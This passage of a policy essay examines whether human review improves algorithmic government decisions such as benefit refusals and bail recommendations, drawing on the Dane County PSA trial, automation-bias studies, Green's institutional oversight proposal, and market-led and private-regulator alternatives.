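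- **The person affected.** People want to take part and give their reasons. But a rushed hearing before a hostile official can be more humiliating than an online form. If a system ignores an important fact, the agency should add that fact for everyone.
- **How the state decides.** The state should have reasons and should treat people as individuals. Designers build reasons into a system when they choose its aims and data, though, and human officials generalise about people too.
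- **Effects on society.** Cheap decisions may tempt a government to use its powers more often, and machine learning may concentrate power. Aziz Huq takes this seriously, but doubts that scattered individuals can correct it by each invoking a right.

His most practical objection is that a reviewer may do more harm than good. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. A human reviewer corrects 40 percent of the wrong decisions but reverses 5 percent of the right ones.

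| | Reviewer checks all decisions | Reviewer checks 1,000 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among those checked | 1,000 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 400 | 160 |
| Right decisions reversed | 450 | 30 |
| Change in total errors | 50 more | 130 fewer |

Checking every decision slightly increases the number of errors, because most decisions were already right and the reviewer wrongly overturns some of them. Checking only appeals reduces errors considerably, but only because the example assumes that 40 percent of the people who appeal have been wronged. If they were no more likely to have been wronged than anyone else, the reviewer would correct 40 errors and add 45.

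Aziz Huq doubts that the people who appeal are the ones who received wrong decisions, since people with money, education or nerve may be more likely to appeal whether or not the decision was wrong. He also cites cases in which human discretion seems to have done damage. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. When probation officers overrode risk scores, their changes made the predictions less accurate. The sentencing example is less clear than the probation one, because a sentence that differs from a colleague's is not necessarily wrong.

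Catherine Taylor's case is harder for Aziz Huq to answer. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was found only when one person checked. Huq argues that the proper question is whether a flawed system classified her, and that the remedy is a better system. That would help the next applicant, but Taylor needed housing in the meantime. Human review is most useful when the person affected has evidence that the database lacks, such as a letter explaining a deposit that South Africa's grant agency mistook for income. Huq's argument is persuasive against reviewing every decision, but much less so against appeals that allow new evidence.

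### What "well-calibrated" would mean

Aziz Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is *calibrated* if its predictions match what happens. For example, if it gives 1,000 people a 20 percent chance of rearrest, about 200 of them are rearrested. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that a tool should not rely on flawed training data, should meet the normal standards of its industry, and should respect due process, privacy and equality.

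The additions matter because statistical calibration leaves many questions unanswered. Suppose a tool gives every defendant either a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance of rearrest, and a court detains everyone with the higher score. Suppose also that we know what each person would have done if released.

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 20 percent | 800, of whom 160 would be rearrested | 400, of whom 80 would be rearrested |
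| Scored 60 percent | 200, of whom 120 would be rearrested | 600, of whom 360 would be rearrested |
| Would not be rearrested | 720 | 560 |
| Detained although they would not be rearrested | 80 (11% of the 720) | 240 (43% of the 560) |

The score is perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet the court detains a far larger share of the blameless people in Group B. A calibrated tool could even be useless. If it gave all 2,000 people a 36 percent chance, it would match the overall rate but would not help the court tell them apart.

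A defendant with a score of 60 percent cannot tell from their own case whether the tool is calibrated, since either outcome fits the prediction. They would need records of hundreds of other cases, and those records contain no outcomes for people the court kept in jail. Individuals would hold the right, but hardly anyone could use it unless an auditor had already tested the system.

### Bias against machines and "awful humans"

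Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people demand far more of machines than of each other. Statistical formulas have outperformed doctors' intuition in studies going back to the 1950s, yet doctors still tend to trust their intuition. Woods wants policymakers to ask whether an algorithm does a task better than whoever does it now, rather than whether it has any flaws. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that laws insist most firmly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport.

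In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) criticise what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that machines should make decisions because people make them badly. They accept that people often decide badly, but deny that a machine does the same job with the bias removed. Machines give more weight to what is easy to count, and many decisions about people have no correct answer. A court can be right or wrong about whether someone committed a burglary, but the proper length of the sentence depends on what punishment is for. Even a prediction of reoffending is unstable, because prison changes how likely someone is to reoffend.

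They also defend some inconsistency, because one biased system can treat the same people unfairly every time. Creel and Hellman worry about shared scores for much the same reason.

How far each argument applies depends on the decision. Woods's comparison suits questions of fact, such as whether a claimant earned less than the legal limit last month. Solove and Matsumi's argument suits sentencing better, and Aziz Huq agrees with them that machines are unfit for decisions with a large moral element. Part of Solove and Matsumi's case is dated, because the tools they describe needed facts as numbers, while a current language model can read a claimant's letter. That removes some of the problem with reducing facts to numbers, but does not settle who should make a moral choice for the state.

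Solove and Matsumi also criticise the "Better Together Argument", the hope that people and machines together will decide better than people alone. Researchers can test this claim directly.

### A randomised trial with judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) assigns points based on criminal record and age to predict whether the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns these predictions into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

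Researchers ran a trial there between 2017 and 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the PSA. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Their counts give these figures:

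| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. The judge did not become noticeably harsher or more lenient overall.

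It is harder to work out whether the decisions improved. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if simply released. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by comparing the two groups. Because the PSA was assigned at random, about the same share of each group would have behaved well if released. Suppose that share is 80 in 100. If the judge releases 60 of the 80 without the PSA and 62 with it, then

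unnecessary bail avoided = (80 − 60) − (80 − 62) = 2 people in 100.

The 80 cancels out, so the researchers do not need to know it. They can count the other kind of mistake directly by checking how many people misbehaved after release.

They found no significant change in the judge's mistakes. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely. The judge also did not reliably override the PSA in the right cases.

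Following the PSA every time would probably have been worse, because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, particularly for people who were not white. Whether the judge beats the score depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed court date or a crime by someone released. For missed court dates, the data support preferring the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed appearance. For violent crime, they support preferring the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime by someone released. They therefore do not clearly support the judge for anyone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as unnecessary bail.

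The trial supports keeping a human judge rather than replacing the judge with the PSA. It gives less support to human review as a way of making a score safe, since the judge did about as well without the PSA. On accuracy alone, the county had little reason to adopt the PSA.

The results might differ in another court. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate additional judges and examined how the estimated effect could change with their biases and with how cases are divided among them. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from paper files without a live hearing. Because these judges don't see the defendant, they have less information beyond what the score uses, so a recommendation might matter more.

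### Do officials trust the computer too much?

Many studies find automation bias, but an experiment with Dutch civil servants did not. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared how readily people followed the same prediction from an algorithm and from a human expert when other evidence contradicted it. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not defer more to the algorithm. The larger experiment also tested *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, and participants showed it whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

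The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. The experiment also tested for automation bias by comparing trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so it could miss people trusting both too much.

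Evidence from real work is also mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes London police officers who judged matches from live facial recognition to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges in several places have made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release people. They have also often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In Dane County, by contrast, when the judge and the algorithm disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

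Telling people about a tool's faults may not help. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which participants received the warnings about COMPAS that the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires for judges. The warnings had no significant effect on the participants' decisions.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, suggests that people override AI advice badly because they mistake hard cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice just when it would help them most. He proposes that decision makers who know this about themselves commit in advance to following the AI. But this is a good idea only where someone has already shown that the AI does better. A judge in Dane County who made that commitment would have required cash bail in about 36 percent of cases instead of 25 percent, with more of it unnecessary.

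It may be possible to keep some human judgment without accepting every override. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (2026) studied people supervising an algorithm for smart vending machines. Selectively rejecting their changes reduced excess stock without reducing sales. But a vending company soon learns whether it ordered too many drinks, while a benefits agency may never learn that it wrongly refused someone. An agency would also need a good legal reason to discard an official's decision that favoured a claimant.

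### How much still holds for current AI

The PSA is a simple formula, and most of the research on reviewers involves tools of that generation. In 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with those of a large language model, which did worse. Language models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

The findings about people are likely to last longer, because they concern how well a reviewer can tell good advice from bad. Better AI could even make the reviewer's task harder. In the earlier example, the system got 10 percent of its decisions wrong. A reviewer who corrected 40 percent of those mistakes would reduce the total number of errors only by reversing fewer than

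400 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 4.4%

of the right decisions. If the system improved until it got only 1 percent wrong, the limit would fall to

40 ÷ 9,900 ≈ 0.4%.

Few officials reading files in a hurry could be that careful. Language models also give their reasons in fluent prose, which might make a wrong recommendation harder to doubt. The Dane County and Dutch experiments did not test this.

What counts as a human decision also becomes less clear as officials begin to use such models for drafting and research. *The right to human decision* warns that mixed decision makers will make human and machine decisions even harder to tell apart. If an official decides from a model's summary of a file, a person has made the decision, but the summary determined what that person knew about the file.

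### What the people affected will accept

People may want human review even if it does not improve decisions. In studies that Woods describes, patients were less willing to book a diagnosis by a machine than by a human, would pay significantly more for a human, and preferred the human even when told that the machine was more effective. But patients can usually refuse medical care, while someone claiming a benefit has less choice and may have more reason to fear the agency handling the claim.

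How fair people find an algorithm's decision depends partly on the task. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked participants to judge workplace decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. Participants found the two equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought the algorithm less fair for tasks that seem to need human skills, such as hiring. An algorithm that checks someone's age against a pension rule might therefore cause less resentment than one that judges whether they are a fit parent.

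Explanations have a less predictable effect. *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (Reuben Binns and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on loans, insurance and similar decisions. The style of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles, but a claimant normally receives only one. Being heard may matter more than the explanation. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people are more willing to obey officials who listen to them, although later researchers have questioned the evidence.

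Giving people what they prefer can lead to worse results. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes, and its human decision makers then found far fewer. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sides with Aziz Huq and suggests that the public may in time demand decisions by AI. That may happen, but a government has to take into account what people prefer now.

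Feeling fairly treated is also different from being governed legitimately. Suppose a benefits office hires a kind official who listens to every claimant and then always enters the computer's answer. Claimants would probably be more satisfied, although the official would have no influence on the result. Conversely, a claimant might resent a correct refusal from a system that the legislature had authorised and auditors had tested. Legitimacy in Lazar's sense depends on proper limits and procedures that the public can find out about, so a survey cannot establish it. An agency can still use surveys to learn whether people distrust a system too much to use it or to appeal.

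### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green thinks governments rely on human oversight for something it cannot do. He defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a prediction or decision. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for it, and found that they take three approaches.

| What the policy does | Number | Green's objection |
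|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a token human |
| Emphasises an official's discretion | 14 | People often override the wrong recommendations |
| Requires "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it precisely, and people struggle to do what it asks |

He also objects that such policies make bad tools look acceptable. Allegheny County defended its child welfare tool partly by pointing out that staff could disagree with it, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion when it allowed COMPAS in sentencing. If the tool makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who failed to catch it.

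Green proposes *institutional oversight* in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that any human oversight works. The agency would then publish the justification for public review, and could not use the algorithm until the public approved. Adding human oversight would not make a tool acceptable if it violated basic rights or was untrustworthy.

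In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also wants to move beyond the person in the loop. He concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency.

Green's demand for evidence would change how agencies design human review. DWP hides its fraud model's score from officials, which is a sensible precaution against automation bias but also stops them from questioning the score. Under Green's rule, the department would have to show that the precaution worked.

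Good evidence also takes time to gather. The Dane County trial assigned cases for 30 months, and an agency cannot run such a trial without using the tool on real people. Green's rule would need an exception for small, supervised pilots, like the one Ho and colleagues propose.

Public approval is the weaker half of the proposal. It would give a system some of the democratic authority that MiDAS and Robodebt lacked, but most voters do not claim benefits, and a promise to catch cheats can be popular. The Dutch childcare affair was barely an issue in the election that followed. Approval would protect claimants better if the agency first had to consult them separately and answer their objections.

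## The argument for leaving oversight to markets and existing law

Green would make an agency show that an algorithm works before using it. Supporters of market-led regulation usually want to let people try a new technology first and have the law respond if it hurts someone. The law professor Gregory Dickinson makes the most detailed case for this in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Adam Thierer makes a similar argument in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

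Dickinson thinks people greet new technology with wonder, then fear, then laws that become outdated. In 1901, for example, Minnesota began requiring licences for elevator operators, only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He would rely instead on the common law, which judges build up case by case, and on other broad principles that apply whatever the technology. Both writers are mainly concerned with companies, but Dickinson's argument also covers governments because he counts due process among his broad principles.

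### What regulators cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among all its members, and that no central body could collect it. Dickinson gives the example of insuring a house against fire. The right amount of cover depends on how the house is built, how quickly the local fire service arrives and how much risk the owner will accept. Even the owner doesn't know the right amount until it is time to choose. In a market, prices let people act on what others know without anyone gathering it in one place. Lawmakers have to guess, and a statute binds everyone to the guess. After at least a century of interest in the question, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people, so Dickinson doubts that lawmakers can write wise rules for generative AI.

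This is a good reason to be wary of both detailed rules about how to build AI and the agencies that use it. When officials in Michigan and Australia averaged people's earnings, the claimants had the information the officials lacked, often in old payslips.

Prices do not correct an agency's mistakes either. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* that users can "vote with their dollar" for companies with good rules, but he adds that this assumes a healthy market. Benefits claimants have no such market. Vendors compete for the agency's business, and an agency may care more about speed, price or the number of frauds detected than about wrongful refusals.

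An overseer can also learn a lot by investigating a random sample of refusals, without having the scattered knowledge Hayek describes. His argument is therefore stronger against an overseer that tells every agency which model to use than against one that requires each agency to measure its errors.

### Who ends up writing the rules

*Regulatory capture* happens when rules come to serve the industry that lawmakers meant to restrain. A company may have a fortune at stake in a new rule, while each voter has only a few dollars, so the company lobbies harder. Regulators also depend on the industry for technical information.

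Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators rushed it through to head off a stricter ballot measure, relying partly on wording from lobbyists. The large technology firms could afford to comply more easily than their smaller rivals, although Dickinson accepts that the law gave users meaningful new rights. Thierer points to television in the 1950s, when federal regulators steered licences towards local stations. He says this prevented DuMont from becoming a national network, and that Americans waited about 30 years for Fox to become the fourth national network.

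The same incentives exist in public decisions, but they often lead to too little oversight. Suppose a vendor has a $20 million contract for a fraud model, and a proposed testing rule would probably end it. The model's mistakes cost 500,000 claimants an average of $60 each, or $30 million in total. Together the claimants have more to lose, but the vendor could sensibly spend a large sum on lobbying, while a claimant with average losses has no reason to spend more than $60. If the vendor defeats the rule, the absence of regulation is itself a result of capture.

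Capture could also undermine an oversight scheme that did pass. An auditor who wants repeat business from an agency may go easy on it, and an official who hopes to work for a vendor may not examine its product closely. If each vendor had to pay for an expensive certificate, small firms might stop bidding. An agency could avoid some of these problems by running the tests itself on every bidder's system, though someone outside the agency would still need to check the tests.

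Dickinson also warns that regulators look after their own careers. The US Food and Drug Administration takes the blame if it approves a dangerous drug, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a good one, so it has reason to be too cautious. An AI overseer might likewise hold up a tool like the one that cleared Wisconsin's backlog of unemployment claims, since few people would blame it for the longer wait.

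Benefits agencies are probably biased too, towards refusing claims, because a payment to a fraudster makes a better news story than a wrongful refusal. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Kent Barnett's research on officials who judge disputes with agencies. The agencies under review hire, pay and promote many of these officials, who may therefore favour them. Dickinson uses this to argue against giving agencies more power over companies, but it also supports having someone outside a benefits agency check how it treats claimants.

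### Rules that outlive the problem

Lawyers call it *ossification* when procedures pile up until an agency can hardly change its rules. Agencies then avoid making rules at all and rely on informal guidance, which is harder for the public to challenge. Statutes can also go out of date as the world changes.

In 1986 Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to stop people breaking into government computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. The law also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and as computers spread, prosecutors could argue that this covered an employee who checked personal email at work. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, which involved a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

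Dickinson draws on a distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules are easier to follow, but standards last longer because courts can apply them to situations nobody foresaw.

Laws about government AI have already run into these problems. The EU AI Act, for example, is behind schedule and would probably miss another scheme like Robodebt.

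However, structural oversight doesn't have to be specific to AI. Canada's directive isn't, and a legislature could go further and require an agency to measure its mistakes whenever it takes away benefits, whether the decision comes from a neural network, a spreadsheet or an official. That would follow Dickinson's own advice to prefer general law. But an agency might not know how much testing was enough, and a vague duty is easier to satisfy with paperwork alone.

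### Fraud, injury and discrimination

Dickinson's most practical claim is that existing law already covers most of the harm that AI could do:

- **False statements.** ChatGPT wrongly asserted that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been in prison for bribery. Defamation law does not require a human author. A company can be liable if a faulty design produced the falsehood, or if it learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it.
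- **Injuries.** Someone hurt by a self-driving car can sue over a defective design. If nobody can find the fault inside the software, a court may be able to apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). It presumes carelessness when an accident is of a kind that usually results from carelessness, and the defendant then has to show otherwise.
- **Deception.** A shopping website with a fake countdown timer breaks the same consumer laws as a lying salesman.
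- **Credit.** A 1974 law against credit discrimination makes lenders give reasons when they refuse someone. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator concluded that this ruled out black-box models that cannot supply specific reasons.

People have also used general law to challenge public bodies successfully. Houston's teachers, Edward Bridges and the challengers of South Africa's grant checks all won at least partial victories in court without relying on a law about AI.

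The Michigan cases show the limits of this approach. Dickinson's detailed examples of AI liability all involve private defendants, and claims against officials are harder to win. Unlike a passenger suing over a faulty car, the claimants in the federal MiDAS case had to prove that earlier case law clearly established the right they claimed, and they lost. Damages may also deter an agency less than they deter a company, since taxpayers pay the agency's damages.

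### How far existing due process law could go

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether existing due process law is enough. Dickinson does not work out what that law would require of an agency that uses AI. Ho and colleagues address this question in their argument for a duty to evaluate. They apply an old standard, the Mathews test, to a new situation, which is close to the method Dickinson recommends.

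Courts could also borrow from tort law. If a claimant showed that an agency had never tested its software, a judge could presume that the error rate was too high unless the agency proved otherwise. This would be new to due process law, but a modest change compared with creating a new regulator.

Another idea comes from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Dickinson discusses. Under his proposal, an AI system is reasonable if it does less harm than the weighted average for everyone who performs the task, including people and other AI systems. Suppose that staff decide 70 percent of a certain type of claim and wrongly refuse 8 percent of them, while AI systems decide the rest and wrongly refuse 4 percent. If every mistake does equal harm, then

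highest acceptable error rate = 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 4% = 6.8%.

A new system that wrongly refused 5 percent would pass, but one that wrongly refused 7 percent would fail, even though it was better than the staff. Diamantis proposed this test for negligence claims, and a court could apply it to a benefits agency only if someone had measured all these error rates. So even an approach based on existing law can require evaluation.

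The two sides would still disagree about who should order the evaluation and when. Dickinson prefers judges because they see real disputes with known facts, and because a bad ruling does less damage than a bad statute. But judges see only the cases that people manage to bring, and the MiDAS litigation took years. American courts are also reluctant to invent procedures, so a legislature may have to create the duty even if judges could apply it sensibly.

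### Permission and the presumption of innocence

Thierer contrasts the *precautionary principle*, under which developers must show that a technology is safe before they may use it, with *permissionless innovation*, under which they may go ahead unless someone shows that it does harm. He compares the first to treating developers as guilty until proven innocent, and credits the second with the success of American computing. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates did not need a licence to sell a new computer or program, whereas new broadcasters faced regulators from the start. Dickinson adds that the risks of a new technology are easy to see and exaggerate, while its benefits tend to come slowly and to many people.

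According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Given what happened in Michigan and Australia, a system that accuses people of fraud based on averaged earnings would seem to pose such a threat.

The comparison with criminal justice also works differently when the innovator is the state. People are generally free to do whatever the law does not forbid, but a government agency needs legal authority for what it does to them. A principle that protects inventors from having to prove their innocence should also protect benefits claimants, who are more entitled to it than the agency is. MiDAS and Robodebt instead made people disprove accusations that a computer had produced.

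Permissionless innovation also works better when people choose their risks. Early buyers of home computers knew they were trying something new, but claimants do not volunteer for an agency's experiments. They may also lose something they cannot recover, such as a home, before problems are fixed.

The argument is more persuasive for tools that cannot take anything away from people. An agency could let staff experiment with AI that drafts letters or, as Wisconsin did, use a model that can approve claims but not refuse them. Requiring full approval for every such tool would waste time and might keep claimants waiting longer. Small pilots with safeguards, which Ho and colleagues support, preserve much of what Thierer values.

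### Can one state regulate AI for the whole country?

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not interfere with that trade too much, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the *dormant commerce clause*.

Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a century of rulings contains a broader principle. A state may burden national trade to some extent, but it may not obstruct it. His starting point is *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). A man wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland, and Washington State refused because it thought there was enough transport already. The Supreme Court ruled that the state was suppressing competition, not protecting its roads. Frazier finds three tests in the opinion and connects them with later cases:

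| A state law is invalid if it | Example | What the state had done |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off access to the national market | *Great A&P Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976) | Mississippi refused milk from states that would not accept its own |
| Splits up a subject that needs one national rule | *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945) | Arizona limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70 |
| Hinders a long-standing federal effort | *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981) | Iowa banned 65-foot trucks from its roads |

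Frazier applies the middle test to New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety protocols and report certain incidents within 72 hours. He thinks a company cannot train one model to suit every state, so the strictest state would in effect make the rules for everyone, including people who could not vote its legislators out. If Congress also did nothing, there might be no rule at all, and he accepts that result. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* similarly warns of an "Algorithmic Articles of Confederation", a reference to the weak union that the Constitution replaced.

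No court has adopted Frazier's doctrine as a whole, and he says each test rests on only a handful of cases. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, he also acknowledges that few people accept the most sweeping view, that a state law must have no effects outside the state.

The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in certain conditions. Frazier replies in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, that the ban did not force farmers in other states to change their whole production process, whereas some AI laws might require such a change. Even an industry group, the American Innovators Network (2025), accepts that a law's practical effects in other states do not by themselves make it invalid.

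An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that online companies can now adapt their products to each state's law. This argument is strong for a rule about how a chatbot treats New Yorkers but weaker for a rule about training, since a company may train a model only once. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, suggests that courts should strike down only laws whose burdens on outsiders clearly exceed their benefits within the state.

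These arguments barely apply to a state's oversight of its own agencies. If Michigan made its unemployment agency test its fraud software, the state would be regulating its own decisions about Michigan claims. Courts also give states more freedom when they buy products than when they regulate other people's trade. A vendor that sold to many states might face many different tests, but states could reduce that burden by agreeing on common ones. Frazier's concern about accountability favours this kind of rule, because most of the people it affects can vote for the legislators who write it.

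### Free-speech challenges

AI companies have also challenged AI laws in court on free speech grounds. In 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which creates realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued five days before the law took effect. It argued that the ban restricted speech based on its content and covered too much lawful expression.

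In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state. The ruling therefore does not settle whether the free-speech argument is right, and xAI has appealed. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who strongly dislikes such apps, thinks the argument is right because the legislature drafted the ban so broadly.

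The First Amendment protects people from the government, so an agency could not use it to avoid testing its own fraud model. A vendor might object to publishing facts about its product, but the agency could make disclosure a condition of the contract, and the vendor could decline the contract. The vendor would have a stronger case against a state that tried to control what the vendor sold to private customers.

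### A conservative reply and the answers to it

Some conservatives oppose market-led regulation. In the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that markets themselves depend on rules, such as competition law and child safety standards. He says companies pursuing profit will not reliably protect privacy or civil liberties, and that only a few control the most advanced models. He thinks governments waited too long to regulate social media, which let dominant firms entrench themselves. He wants targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, without heavy regulation.

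Dickinson could agree with part of this, since competition and consumer law are general laws. He would object to new rules for AI, arguing that the dominant firms would help write them and become harder to challenge. He also warns against the "Nirvana fallacy" of comparing a flawed present with an ideal regulator instead of a real one. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports this warning, since a real overseer, the Ombudsman, cleared it.

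But the same test applies to Dickinson's alternative. Real courts have deadlines, immunities and long delays, and most people with MiDAS fraud findings never appealed. Thayer's argument is mainly about companies, but it is if anything stronger for benefits, because if even a competitive market needs rules, an agency whose claimants cannot go elsewhere seems to need them more.

### Federal policy in December 2026

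Congress has not passed any of the main proposals to regulate advanced AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an agreement with President Trump on the safety of advanced models, one of several voluntary measures.

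*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, the kind of permission Thierer opposes. None of the three would override stronger state laws. As recently as June, a bipartisan draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

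The Trump administration has also pressured the states. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed. Colorado replaced it in May with a law that takes effect in January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). xAI had sued over the old law in April, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended as of October.

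The main federal proposals focus more on the companies that develop advanced AI than on the agencies that use AI to make decisions. A regulator for the most powerful models would probably never look at a small program that scores benefit claims. The White House's new AI task force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The main safeguards for federal agencies' own decisions are still those in OMB's memorandum, which OMB can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

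## Private regulators, insurance and the evidence on what regulation costs

Some opponents of new public regulation would leave AI to the courts, while others would give much of the oversight to licensed private regulators, insurers, or companies that set their own rules and share the results with government. Most of these proposals concern commercial AI, so it helps to apply them to a hypothetical public system.

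Suppose a state pays a vendor for software that decides who qualifies for a benefit. The software handles 200,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 8,000 people. They lose an average of $2,500 each, or $20 million in total, which the state keeps.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would probably have to buy services from these regulators.

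Hadfield and Clark think AI regulation has two gaps. Legislators lack the technical knowledge to write workable rules, but if they leave the details to industry, private bodies end up making choices that belong to voters. For example, a report on bias in AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) treats discrimination largely as a matter of statistics, although legislators and courts have developed much richer ideas of it. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 ISO standards on AI, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents. If an agency judged its software by standards like these, most claimants could not read them, which fits badly with Lazar's publicity requirement.

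Their alternative is a *regulatory market*, which would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, either as numbers, such as a maximum accident rate, or as principles.
2. Companies and non-profit organisations apply for licences as private regulators. To get one, they must show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. The government requires the firms it wants to regulate to hire a licensed regulator.
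4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can penalise them. It might also build new tools, such as software that continuously samples a client's decisions.
5. Firms can switch regulators. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to guarantee that they all meet the government's goals.
6. The government audits the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

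In the invented case, the legislature might cap wrongful refusals by the software at 2 percent of claims, half the present rate. One private regulator might re-examine a random sample of refusals each month. Another might use AI to reread every file and pass the doubtful ones to caseworkers. The vendor would hire one of them, and the state would check that regulator's results against a sample of its own. Lawmakers would not need to know in advance which test works best, which partly answers Hayek's worry about what regulators cannot know.

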